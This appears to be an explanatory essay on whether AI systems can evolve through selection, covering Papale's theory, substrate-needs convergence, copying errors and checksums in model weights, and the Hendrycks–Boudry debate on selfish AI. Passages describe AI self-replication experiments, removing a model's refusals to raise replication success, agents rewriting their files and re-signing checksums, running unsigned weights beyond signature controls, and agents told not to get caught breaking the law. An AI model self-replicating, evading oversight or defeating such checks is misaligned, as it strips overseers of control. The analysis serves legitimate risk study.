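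Papale (2021), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, accepts that persistence counts but argues that it explains too little by itself. If a thousand machines differ in how long they last and nobody replaces them, most of the survivors after some years will be of the durable kinds, so selection will have changed the make-up of the population. But the population can only shrink, and it will probably disappear before any machine has accumulated a series of useful changes. Selection can then explain why a trait became common (Godfrey-Smith's "distribution explanation") but can hardly explain how a complex new trait arose (his "origin explanation").

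The aspen avoids this problem because it keeps growing new trunks. But each new trunk grows from older ones and can inherit their distinctive traits, so Papale thinks the trunks are reproducing. If so, the aspen evolves as a population of trunks and is not an example of evolution without reproduction.

### How memory takes the place of heredity

Charbonneau (2014), in *Populations without Reproduction*, split reproduction into two processes, multiplication and inheritance. Multiplication replaces the individuals that die, and inheritance preserves the effects of selection, which would otherwise vanish with each generation. Charbonneau argued that a population could evolve if anything at all did these two jobs.

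He illustrated this with bacteria that cannot divide. A researcher makes a batch of several varieties, adds a poison, counts the survivors of each variety and enters the counts in a spreadsheet. The researcher then makes a new batch in the same proportions as the survivors and adds the poison again. After enough rounds, the most resistant variety takes over without any bacterium reproducing.

Papale turned this idea into a new version of Lewontin's conditions:

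- Variation: individuals differ in ways that affect their fitness. Fitness here means the capacity to maintain or increase the share of one's own type in the population, by whatever means.
- Memory: the make-up of the population at one time is correlated with its make-up earlier.
- Regeneration: the population maintains or increases its numbers by some process of multiplication.

Selection can change the mix of types with only variation and memory, but building up new adaptations also requires regeneration. Memory is a property of the whole population, unlike heredity, which is a relation between parents and offspring. Both ordinary heredity and the spreadsheet produce memory.

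Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, object that the bacteria in this example are not evolving, because the researcher does all the remembering and regenerating and the population would die out without the researcher. They compare the bacteria to a swimmer who looks excellent only because people underwater are moving her arms and legs. Pigeon breeders also interfere, but the pigeons themselves still reproduce.

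They also criticize Papale's definition of memory. Suppose half a population is black and half white, and each black individual has three offspring while each white one has one. The next generation is 75% black. This is a textbook case of natural selection, but because the mix has changed so much, the population would have a weak memory under Papale's definition. The wording does seem wrong, though the idea can probably be saved. Memory should depend on whether the new generation reflects each type's success in the old one, and here it does so exactly.

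Zhang and Li conclude that nobody has shown complex adaptations evolving in nature without parents and offspring, and that anyone who wants to change the theory has to produce such a case. Charbonneau had pointed to some fish in which hormones that the adults release into the water affect the sex ratio of the next generation, and suggested that the water holds a kind of memory. Zhang and Li reply that every fish still has parents, from whom it inherits its response to the hormones.

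### A simulation without parents

In October 2026 Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, described a simulation in which the environment does the job of the spreadsheet. Niche construction is the process by which living things alter their surroundings in ways that help later generations, as beavers do when they build dams. Biologists usually study it alongside reproduction. The simulation leaves reproduction out:

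1. A small environment, such as a pore in a rock, produces units of two types, A and B, at random. Each type has its own starting rate of production.
2. A unit may alter the environment so that it produces more units of the same type in future. The two types differ in how strongly they do this.
3. At regular intervals an extinction removes every unit, but the alterations remain.
4. Production begins again, at rates that depend on the starting rates and on all the alterations so far.

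No unit makes another, and because the old units go extinct, they can influence the new ones only through the changes they left behind.

In the first runs, the environment initially produced B at twice the rate of A. When only A altered the environment and resources were unlimited, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B also altered the environment, but half as strongly, B was ahead at first. With limited resources, A then needed more than a dozen extinctions to reach a similar share.

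The researchers next gave both types the same starting rate but let each B last 20 time steps and each A only 10. They lengthened the interval between extinctions to 50 steps so that the difference in lifespan could have an effect.

| Which types alter the environment | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | B dominates, because its units last longer |
| Only A | A soon dominates |
| Both, A twice as strongly as B | Similar numbers of each |
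| Both, with A's effect doubled again | A dominates even before the first extinction |

Durability can therefore offset a weaker effect on the environment, up to a point. The last experiment used a grid of 100 environments, only one of which produced A at the start. B again lasted twice as long as A, and only A altered its surroundings. At each extinction, a unit had a 1% chance of drifting into a neighbouring environment instead of disappearing. A dominated the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost entirely replaced B after 35. This experiment is a less pure case than the others, because a few units survive each extinction and help bring about more of their type somewhere new. Environments full of A were multiplying, and Papale and colleagues suggest that something similar could explain how reproduction itself began.

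The simulation's main limit, which Papale and colleagues acknowledge, is that it adds no mutations. A and B are the only types throughout, so the results show how selection could change a mix of types but not how it could produce anything new. The programmers also built in the rule that units promote their own type. The simulation shows that this kind of evolution is coherent, but not how often real things follow such a rule. Papale and colleagues name corporations and social institutions among the things that might evolve this way.

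### Chip designs as an illustration

Computer chips, for example, do not reproduce, but factories make more of the designs that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that data centres start with 1,000 processors of design A and 1,000 of design B, and that A does 20% more work for the same money. All the processors wear out after five years, and the factories then divide the next batch between the designs in proportion to the work each has done.

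A's share of the second batch is 1.2 / (1.2 + 1), or about 55%. After five replacements it is 71%, and after ten it is 86%. The same equation describes the growth of Lewontin's bacteria, if the work a processor does is treated as its fitness. By the tenth replacement, the original processors have long since been scrapped. Their influence survives in the factories' order books, the software programmers wrote for design A, and the production lines engineers adjusted to make it.

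This meets all three of Papale's conditions. The designs differ in fitness, the orders and software provide memory, and the factories regenerate the population. Engineers also introduce new variation whenever they revise a design, so improvements can accumulate, which they could not do in the simulation.

No particular old processor is the parent of a new one, so the example does not meet the usual condition of heredity between parent and offspring. It also seems to fail Zhang and Li's swimmer test, because people and their factories supply all the memory and regeneration. Failing that test may not rule out evolution here, since Zhang and Li confine their argument to biology and leave open whether culture can evolve without reproduction. But even if the mix of processors evolves, it does not do so independently.

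A processor design can also be described more simply as a scaffolded reproducer, like a virus. Engineers usually develop a new design by copying and changing an old one, so the design files have parents even though the processors do not, and ordinary evolutionary theory covers the designs. Memory is more useful for explaining advantages that are not in the file, such as a large stock of compatible software, which may help even a later design that engineers drew from scratch.

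### Selection inside a machine that maintains itself

Ellen and Landry apply evolution to the inside of an AI. They call their theory substrate needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a system is made of. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of posts on the theory, it concerns AI that forms a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem, and it implies that the only way to be safe is never to build one. Nobody has built one yet, and whether machines could make all their own parts is a separate question.

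Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment Is Not Enough?*, summarised the argument with Ellen's help, without saying whether he believed it. Put together with Ellen's own account, it goes roughly like this:

1. Hardware wears out, so a fully autonomous AI must keep making new parts. It must also keep learning, because the world around it changes.
2. The parts, and the code stored in them, vary. They therefore form a population in which some variants last longer or spread further than others.
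3. Selection among them favours whatever helps the machinery to survive and grow, even if this conflicts with the AI's original goals.
4. No controller inside the AI could detect and correct enough of these changes to stop the process.
5. Machines and living things need different conditions. Making silicon wafers, for example, takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. Machinery that keeps expanding will therefore eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

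One reader of Petillo's post suggested that a superintelligent AI could recognise the danger and stop modifying itself. Petillo replied that machinery has to modify itself to cope with a changing environment, and that a developer who ignored the danger might build a rival AI without such restraint. The first part of this reply combines the need to replace hardware as it wears out with the need to adapt to change, and these are partly separable. An AI could replace a worn processor with an identical one without learning anything. How much it would have to learn depends on how much its surroundings changed and how ambitious its goals were.

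#### Whether one AI is a population

The most obvious objection is that a single coherent AI has no competitors. Ellen answers that such an AI would still have many parts, which would be in different places, hold different code and wear out at different times. Selection could act on those parts even if there were only one AI. Papale's theory strengthens this reply because it does not require the parts to reproduce. The AI's factories could regenerate them, and its records could supply the memory.

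Ellen argues that evolution could fail to happen only if none of an enormous number of variants ever had the slightest advantage, which is hardly believable. This establishes the weaker kind of selection, in which the mix of parts shifts, as the mix of tyres on a fleet of buses does when the owner reorders the brands that last. But Ellen needs more than this, because the AI's goals would give way only if changes accumulated over many rounds in a direction the AI did not want. An AI that decides which parts to make can use its own criteria, as the buses' owner or a breeder does.

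Petillo compares the danger to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that start to multiply out of control, but some escape and kill the body. He adds that a variant that spread inside an AI might make the AI better at surviving, in which case its defences might be less likely to remove it. A critic replied that evolution favours reproduction, but people have fewer children than they did a century ago. This is good evidence that intelligent beings can act against selection for several generations, but weaker evidence that they can do so indefinitely, since any group that keeps having large families will make up a growing share of the population.

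#### How long it would take

Several readers accepted that selection might eventually prevail but doubted that this mattered. If that took longer than humanity would have lasted anyway, the argument could be correct and still give people no reason to avoid building the AI. One reader thought the Sun might die before the effect became measurable.

Ellen expects human extinction within a few hundred years at most. He notes that code can spread between machines without waiting for a new generation of hardware, and that an AI's own learning would produce better variants than random mutation does. Both points are reasonable, but he has not calculated a rate. His main numerical evidence is that technology's energy use has grown exponentially for about a thousand years. If that continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. That would be a disaster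 whether or not anything had evolved, so it is weak evidence of how fast selection would act.

Estimates can differ so much because some parts of a system are replaced far more often than others. As a rough calculation, suppose that one part in a million is a variant with a 1% advantage at each round of replacement. By the equation used for the chips, the variant needs about 1,390 rounds to reach half the population. If a round is the five-year life of a processor, this takes about 6,900 years. If the variant is code that the system recopies every day, it takes less than four years, so any danger would come mainly from code.

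#### Whether a controller could stop it

Ellen and his critics agree that their disagreement is mostly about control. In the example above, the variant would decline despite its 1% advantage if a controller removed 2% of its copies in every round. The controller would not have to predict everything or catch every copy, but it would have to recognise the variant as harmful.

Critics think an AI could resist evolution with error correction and redundancy. One proposed an unchanging core that stores its goals in many identical copies and directs other systems that do learn. Another imagined 100 layers of defence that would replace any layer that went wrong, so evolution could change the system only if all 100 failed at once.

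Ellen accepts that redundancy works for simple errors. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, the system can restore the damaged file by comparing it with a good copy, and engineers can make such errors extremely rare. Backups also work well in aircraft, whose software does not change constantly. But code that is supposed to learn has no fixed original to compare it with. A change might improve the code, or it might do harm only in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Ellen notes that a neural network's weights can contain behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, and that finding it may take more computation than anyone could carry out.

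This is a serious problem for the 100 layers. They give great protection if they fail independently, but a variant that escapes one layer because it looks harmless will probably escape every other layer that uses a similar test. Landry gives the example of the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight. The company and its regulator had safety procedures that should have prevented this, and two earlier crashes had already made them wary, but small oversights combined in a way that nobody was checking for.

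The example shows that layered controls sometimes fail, but not that failures must build up until control is lost. Airliners as a whole are very safe. Ellen's reply also does not rule out the unchanging core. Such a core might misjudge the systems it directs, but its own goals would not drift, and it could keep testing those systems against those goals.

Ellen and Landry can rule this out only with their strongest claim, that an AI always needs more control to preserve its values than is possible. Petillo says that proving this is beyond the scope of his post, and he later wrote that the claim depends on mathematics "beyond the scope of what I understand or can write about". When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen answered that few people would recognise one if they saw it, and that they would first have to spend a lot of time understanding the premises. Without that proof, the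 argument gives a reason to expect some selection inside a self-maintaining AI, but not to think that the AI could never control it.

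## Mutation: where variation comes from when copies are exact

AI systems differ mainly because people and programs change them between one copy and the next. Living things mutate because cells make mistakes when they copy DNA, but a program that copies a file normally makes none. A common objection is that software therefore cannot evolve. However, Lewontin's condition on variation requires only that individuals differ, wherever the differences come from.

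Exact copying would still limit evolution if nothing else supplied variation. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that build copies of themselves, uses a distinction from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Things that multiply and pass on their traits but never vary are "units of selection", while those that also vary are "units of evolution". If a population of units of selection begins with several kinds, one can displace the others, but no new kinds appear.

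### How often a copy goes wrong

The largest Qwen model in Palisade's experiments has 122 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 2 × 10¹² bits, or 244 gigabytes. Suppose that one bit in 10¹⁵ changes during copying without the hardware detecting it. This is an assumption, not a measurement. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, give 10⁻¹⁵ as a desirable target for self-replicating machines on the Moon, and say that space systems routinely achieve 10⁻⁹. On that assumption:

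expected errors per copy = 2 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.002

About one copy in 500 would contain a wrong bit. Ellery and Eiben give an average error rate of about 10⁻⁸ for human DNA, which comes to 30 errors in a genome of 3 billion letters.

Most wrong bits in a model would make no noticeable difference. In one common 16-bit format, seven of the bits hold the fine digits of a weight. An error in one of them changes that weight by half at most and leaves the other 122 billion weights unchanged. But an error in the highest bit of the exponent can multiply the weight by about 3 × 10³⁸, which would probably wreck the model's output. Useful errors would be extremely rare. Any particular bit changes in one copy in 10¹⁵, so at a million copies a day, that change would take about 2.7 million years to appear once.

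A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, makes accidental changes rarer still. The program recalculates it from the copy and, if the two numbers differ, discards the copy and starts over. A damaged copy has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching a 32-bit checksum by luck, so the rate of faulty copies that get through falls from one in 500 to about one in 2 trillion. With a 256-bit checksum, they would effectively never occur.

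Boudry and Friederich complained that Hendrycks had not said whether AI's mutations would be copying errors or changes that designers introduce. On these numbers, copying errors hardly matter. But a checksum detects only changes made after it was calculated. If an agent edits its own files and then calculates a new checksum, every later copy will pass.

### Eigen's error threshold

Copying can also be too inaccurate for evolution. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen described what *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (2005) calls a limit on the information that a genome can store at a given mutation rate. In the simplest version, which *Quasispecies Made Simple* (2005) restates, one sequence is the fittest and all its mutants share the same lower fitness. The fittest sequence persists only if

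σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1

where L is the number of sites in the sequence, u is the chance of an error at each site, and σ is how many times faster the fittest sequence reproduces than the mutants do. The term (1 − u)ᴸ is the share of its offspring that contain no errors. For each offspring that a mutant leaves, the fittest sequence therefore leaves σ(1 − u)ᴸ exact copies of itself. If that number is below 1, the fittest sequence dwindles away despite its advantage.

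A simple molecule that reproduces twice as fast as its mutants but makes an error at one site in a hundred can keep up with them only if it has at most 68 sites. With 69, it produces slightly fewer than one exact copy of itself for each offspring a mutant produces.

For the AI model at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, (1 − u)ᴸ is 0.998, so an advantage of about 0.2% is enough to preserve the exact original. At 10⁻⁹, each copy would contain about 2,000 errors, and no realistic advantage could preserve the original. But the threshold depends on how fitness varies among the mutants, and since most errors in the weights do little harm, a population might lose the original file and still work.

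When copying is exact, u is zero and any advantage can persist, however small. Living things face a trade-off, because the copying errors that give them new traits also damage existing ones. AI developers can copy exactly, make changes separately, and keep the old version while they test the new one. An agent that changed itself without keeping a backup would lose this protection. If its edits spoiled a third of its copies, its line would have to multiply 1.5 times as fast as its rivals to hold its share.

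### Where the differences come from

| Source of variation | Who or what makes the change | Whether the next copy inherits it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | Faulty hardware or stray radiation | Yes, unless a checksum reveals it |
| New training run | A developer's engineers and their training software | Yes, because it is in the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | Yes, if the copy uses the changed weights |
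| Merging | Anyone with two or more compatible models | Yes, because it is in the weights |
| Edited prompt | A user, a developer or an AI agent | Only if the parent passes on the text |
| Stored memory | Usually the agent, as it works | Only if the copy includes the memory files |
| Rewritten harness | Programmers or the agent | Only if the copy includes the new code |

A new training run can change a great deal at once, as the gap between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 in Palisade's tests suggests. It is less clear what a newly trained model inherits. Its makers may start from an older model's weights or reuse only the data and methods. *Environmental Adaptation and Differential Replication in Machine Learning* (2020) treats both as inheritance, in a classification that ranges from sharing a dataset to copying the model itself.

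Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data. Sometimes the result is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that is used with the original. Fine-tuning could easily affect how well a model replicates, for example by removing its refusals. If somebody removed Qwen3.5-122B's refusals, and it succeeded as often in the runs it had refused as in the others, the share of all Palisade's runs that produced a working copy would rise from 7% to 19%. Every copy of the new weights would inherit the improvement.

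#### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several models without training a new one. It works best when the models are fine-tuned versions of the same original, because corresponding weights then do similar jobs. The simplest method averages them. Suppose that a weight is 0.10 in the original, that fine-tuning raised it to 0.14 in model A, and that it is still 0.10 in model B. The average is 0.12, so the merged model gets half of A's change. Another method adds each model's changes to the original:

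merged weight = original + (A − original) + (B − original)

This gives 0.14 and keeps the whole change. If B has a useful change in some other weight, the merged model can have both changes. But changes that were useful separately may interfere when combined, so developers still have to test the merged model.

Merging models resembles sex in that it combines traits from different parents, although a merged model can have any number of parents. Freitas and Merkle quote Merkle's 1989 advice to leave sex out of artificial self-replicating systems, because exchanging genes contributes so much to evolution. People who merge models are adding a process very similar to the one he advised leaving out.

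#### Prompts, memories and harnesses

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so what an agent learns on the job usually goes into its prompt, memory or code. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, give the example of Continual Harness, a 2026 system whose agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and subagents during one continuous run. The system can also update the underlying model without starting again. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 also produces coding agents that rewrite their own code.

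A new copy inherits what is in the files that go with it. In Palisade's chain of copies across four countries, each copy passed on the original prompt. If an agent copied its weights and prompt but not its memory files, the new agent would have the same abilities but none of what the old one had learned since it started.

### Random, designed and acquired changes

Biologists call mutations random because they are no more likely to occur when they would be useful. If no bacterium in a population can resist an antibiotic, the population depends on a resistance mutation arising by chance. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI could evolve faster because it need not rely on chance. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports several of their reasons: AI systems can save what they learn in a form that later versions inherit, combine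 improvements through adapters and merges, and take code from public libraries.

Bacteria do something similar to the last of these when they acquire resistance genes from quite different bacteria, a process called horizontal gene transfer, but they do not choose the genes they need. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes the argument that a language model could predict what it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code and add it.

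The old idea that acquired traits can be inherited is usually associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles their parent built up at work, because nothing writes the change into the parent's DNA. Engineers can write such changes into a robot's genome. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* (2019) describes robots whose bodies evolve, so each new robot has to learn to move its own body. This took about 100 attempts, and the robots learned faster if they started with their parents' learned controllers.

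According to *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023), the hard part of passing on what a robot has learned is translating it back into the robot's genes. With a language model this is almost trivial, because training changes the weights, and saving the file is enough to copy them. Mistakes are passed on just as easily. If an agent stores a false belief in its memory, its copies start with that belief.

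A programmer can make a change in a minute that copying errors would take millions of years to produce, even at a million copies a day. AI has less of an advantage over living things, since some bacteria divide every 20 minutes and have enormous populations, while a large training run can take months. Prompts, memories and code can change much faster, but quick changes do not always add up to lasting progress. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most systems that try to improve themselves without human help soon level off. So AI can vary in useful ways much more quickly than DNA does, but we can't tell from this how long the improvement will continue.

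### Whether designed variation is still Darwinian

Evolution guided by human design still counts as natural selection under Lewontin's conditions, as Boudry and Friederich accept, but selection may then explain less of the result. If an engineer correctly works out why a new design will be better, selection explains why the design spread but contributes little to the design itself.

Counting the alternatives that selection rejects gives a rough measure of its contribution. If half of an engineer's changes are improvements, a test that separates them from the rest supplies one bit of information per change. If an AI proposes a thousand edits and the test keeps one, selection supplies about ten bits. If the only source of variation is a random error in a file of 2 × 10¹² bits, and flipping only one of those bits would help, selection supplies about 41 bits. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind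 system that generates code, tests it and builds on what works, falls between the engineer and the random error.

Boudry and Friederich also note that AI developers borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. Suppose one company gives its agents a better memory system and all its rivals copy it within a month. Selection can then no longer favour that company's agents for their memory. In Boudry and Friederich's view, natural selection explains less as such borrowing becomes more common. But bacteria also acquire genes from one another, and antibiotic resistance still evolves. The gene for resistance spreads because bacteria that have it survive, whichever lineage they belong to. The memory system may spread among agents in much the same way, even if no single line of agents displaces the others.

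### Machines built not to evolve

If evolution requires variation, engineers could try to build machines that copy themselves without varying. Freitas and Merkle recommend this for molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products, and perhaps more machines, from individual molecules. Their book and the guidelines it reproduces describe several methods:

- Use a blueprint of the finished machine, not a recipe for building it. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could copy itself, preferred a recipe because he wanted his machines to evolve. A change to an early step in a recipe can alter the whole machine, while a change to a late step can make a small adjustment.
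- Have the machine check its instructions against a checksum and stop building if they do not match.
- Encrypt the instructions so that a single error scrambles all of them.
- Broadcast the instructions from a central transmitter, so that the machines do not carry their own.
- Prevent the machines from exchanging instructions with one another.

The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler thought that such machines would be unlikely to evolve anyway, because their designs are brittle. Living things descend from ancestors that survived a long series of small mutations, but a random change to an engine's design usually stops the engine from working. Experiments with Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, support the general idea. In one study cited by Ellery and Eiben, some programs could copy themselves but not evolve, because every possible mutation stopped them from copying. The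 argument fits neural networks poorly, because small changes to the weights usually leave a network working, and training depends on this. AI would therefore need checksums or encryption to make it similarly brittle.

#### Self-replicating space probes

The same question arose in a debate about extraterrestrial life. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that a technological civilisation would send out probes that copy themselves at each star, and that such probes would have reached us by now if anyone had built them. According to the blog Centauri Dreams, Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that nobody would build the probes because they would be too much like viruses. Sagan expected them to evolve beyond their makers' control.

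Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (extraterrestrial intelligence), argues that error-correcting codes can make mutations as rare as the designers want. These codes add bits that a computer can use to reconstruct damaged ones. The computer only has to flip a damaged bit back, whereas cells spend energy physically repairing their DNA. Ellery adds that a probe would need to copy itself accurately for only 23 generations to fill the Galaxy.

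The task is harder than that number suggests, because a dangerous mutant could appear in any line of descent. Suppose each probe builds three more and carries a file as large as the 122-billion-parameter model. The probes would make about 140 billion copies over 23 generations. At one error in 500 copies, roughly 280 million would have a new error. Adding a 32-bit checksum would reduce the expected number to about 0.06. Ellery's conclusion still holds if designers set the error rate according to the size of the whole population.

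A limit on the number of generations would help too. Ellery has proposed biologically inspired controls of this kind.

Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes a cap on how many times probes can replicate, similar to the limit on how often most human cells can divide. Cancer cells escape that limit, and a probe whose replication counter failed would also leave far more descendants than other probes. Ellery therefore suggests extra error correction for critical instructions, such as the number of offspring.

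#### Errors in the hardware

Machines built from perfect instructions can still have defects. Freitas and Merkle report an objection from Chris Phoenix and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a robot arm with a small defect might build other arms with the same defect, even though the blueprint had not changed. The defect would then be heritable, and no checksum on the blueprint would detect it.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that such errors could stop the probes from spreading. In his simple model, each generation works 95% as well as the one before, so a probe's quality after n generations is 0.95ⁿ. Replication slows as quality falls and stops when quality drops below 10%, which happens after 45 generations. If the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home.

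Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid this. Cells also use imperfect machinery to build more of the same machinery, but their error rate stabilises if the machinery is accurate enough. He thinks designers would not bother to reach that accuracy because they would gain little from probes that arrived thousands of years after their deaths. This guess about motives would have to be true of every civilisation for his argument to work.

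The model also assumes that all probes deteriorate at the same rate. A line that lost 7% of its quality per generation would stop after about 32 generations, while one that lost 3% would stop after about 76. Selection would favour the more accurate builders, so hardware errors might start the evolution that the designers tried to prevent.

#### Machines that learn

Ellery and Eiben combine error correction with fixed neural networks, limits on communication, and control over scarce materials that the machines need. But they concede that these measures may only slow evolution, and they warn that partial control is dangerous because it gives an illusion of control. Another practical difficulty is that the machines' circuits would vary slightly in manufacture and need individual adjustment, and a circuit that can adjust itself can also learn.

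The difficulty is much greater for AI agents, which people value largely because they learn and adapt. Freitas and Merkle warn that replicators become less safe as they gather information from more sources, pass richer memories to their offspring and exchange information with other kinds of replicators. AI agents can already do all three. Error correction cannot separate good lessons from bad ones, and Ellen objects to relying on backups for the same reason.

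Rana and Singh propose controlling the changes instead of preventing them. Developers would record each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories, adapters and merges, and would issue signed variants that they could later revoke. A digital signature works like a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can create, so an agent without the key could rewrite its own files but could not sign the result. The missing signature would stop the altered copy only on computers set to block unsigned systems, and anyone who downloads open weights can run them on a computer without that restriction.

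## Selection: who or what decides which AI systems are copied

New variants change a population only if some leave more copies than others. People still make most of the decisions that determine which AI systems are copied. Developers choose which version of a model to release, customers choose which one to pay for, and hobbyists choose which open-weight models to download and alter. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether these choices keep AI under control, as a farmer's choices do with cattle, or whether competition leaves nobody in charge of the outcome.

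### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape AI systems.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

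To support the first step, Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary, because armies and companies need different things from them. Each version will resemble earlier ones, even if developers reuse only the data or the design. And some versions will spread further than others, which he compares to the history of web browsers. Google's Chrome gained features and users, while Internet Explorer fell behind until Microsoft retired it in 2022. Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

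The second step relies on evidence from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. Altruism also evolves, but mostly towards relatives and those who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either kind of altruism would protect people from AI systems far more capable than themselves. Copies of one model might count as close relatives, but that would favour altruism towards one another rather than towards people.

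Much of the argument's appeal comes from Hendrycks's story about the limits that companies set for their AI agents. One company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they usually earn more, and other companies adopt them. Another rule in the story lets an agent risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits. Suppose that an illegal shortcut earns $1 million and regulators detect one case in ten. A fine above $10 million would make the shortcut lose money on average, so law-abiding agents would earn more. A government that can detect and punish the offence can therefore change which agents spread.

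Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly, to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret. The definition might even cover a combine harvester, since it replaces farm workers. This breadth makes the conclusion easier to establish but less alarming, because a machine can put people out of work, or displace its rivals as Chrome did, without seeking power or resisting shutdown.

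### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They argue that AI meets Lewontin's minimal definition, under which it doesn't matter who or what does the selecting, but that the tendency to produce selfish creatures is a feature of blind selection, in which nobody sets the criteria.

In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. This is fair when asking whether a population evolves, but a mistake when asking which traits will spread. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed, or at least did not breed, the dogs that attacked them.

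Boudry and Friederich use a framework of Godfrey-Smith's that places evolving populations along several dimensions, from standard Darwinian cases to marginal ones. Commercial AI is unusual on most of them:

| Dimension | Standard Darwinian case | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors that supply variation | Exact; developers make changes separately |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a complete redesign |
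| Borrowing between lines of descent | Little | Frequent |
| Reason for success | Mostly the individual's own traits | Its traits, but also its maker's marketing and market power |
| Choice of what succeeds | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

The choice of what succeeds matters most to Boudry and Friederich's argument. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4, which did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selfish behaviour to spread as long as people make such decisions and penalise it.

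They define domestication by who controls reproduction, so a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army that selects AI systems for lethality is breeding them in the same sense. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) describes the selection pressures on AI as relatively benign overall, but warns that military models will evolve to suit military needs, and that evil or mistaken people may then give them bad orders.

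### Whether a market can act as a breeder

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a market can produce results that none of its members wanted, but argue that competition has also made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed poor security at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

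These examples depend on customers who care about safety, on regulation, or on courts that make companies pay for accidents. Airline passengers want a plane that won't crash, but a company that buys an AI system to write advertisements has much less reason to care whether the system manipulates the people who read them. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that markets can select for safe AI if unsafe AI hurts the seller or the buyer enough.

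Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences between AI and other technologies. Regulators can concentrate on a few known ways for a reactor to fail, such as losing its coolant, but AI has too many uses for that. Engineers also understand neural networks much less well than they understand aircraft. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked in ignorance for most of history and still controlled what they selected. But they also mention that potato breeders, who controlled selection too, sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident when a dormant gene became active again.

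### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry gave biologists' support to part of Hendrycks's warning in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (April 2026). They agreed with Boudry and Friederich that it matters who controls reproduction, and they distinguish breeder from ecosystem scenarios on that basis. They argue that in an ecosystem, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems.

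*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, 2026) reports researchers' view that evolving AI wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people to be dangerous. Their example is rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the behaviour of mammals. They also argue that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that people need. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier article on the ethics of robots that evolve physically, likewise warned that large numbers of cooperating robots could do serious harm even if they were only as intelligent as animals.

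Boudry responded with a letter to PNAS, the journal that had published the paper. The longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, takes its title from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who chops an enchanted broom in half and gets two. The three scientists replied in July, and Boudry answered them in *What Does AI Want?*. By then the two sides agreed on a good deal, including the danger of blind selection, but they still disagreed on four points.

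#### Many selectors

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. They think the selection of AI systems "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. A developer may select for docility, but a social platform may then select for whatever keeps people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at breaking into computers.

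Boudry answers that domestication never had central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking of them as breeding. Their preferences differed, so they produced many kinds of dog. He thinks that having many selectors likewise makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. If a criminal breeds a harmful AI, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, just as the harm of cigarettes comes from the companies that designed them to be addictive.

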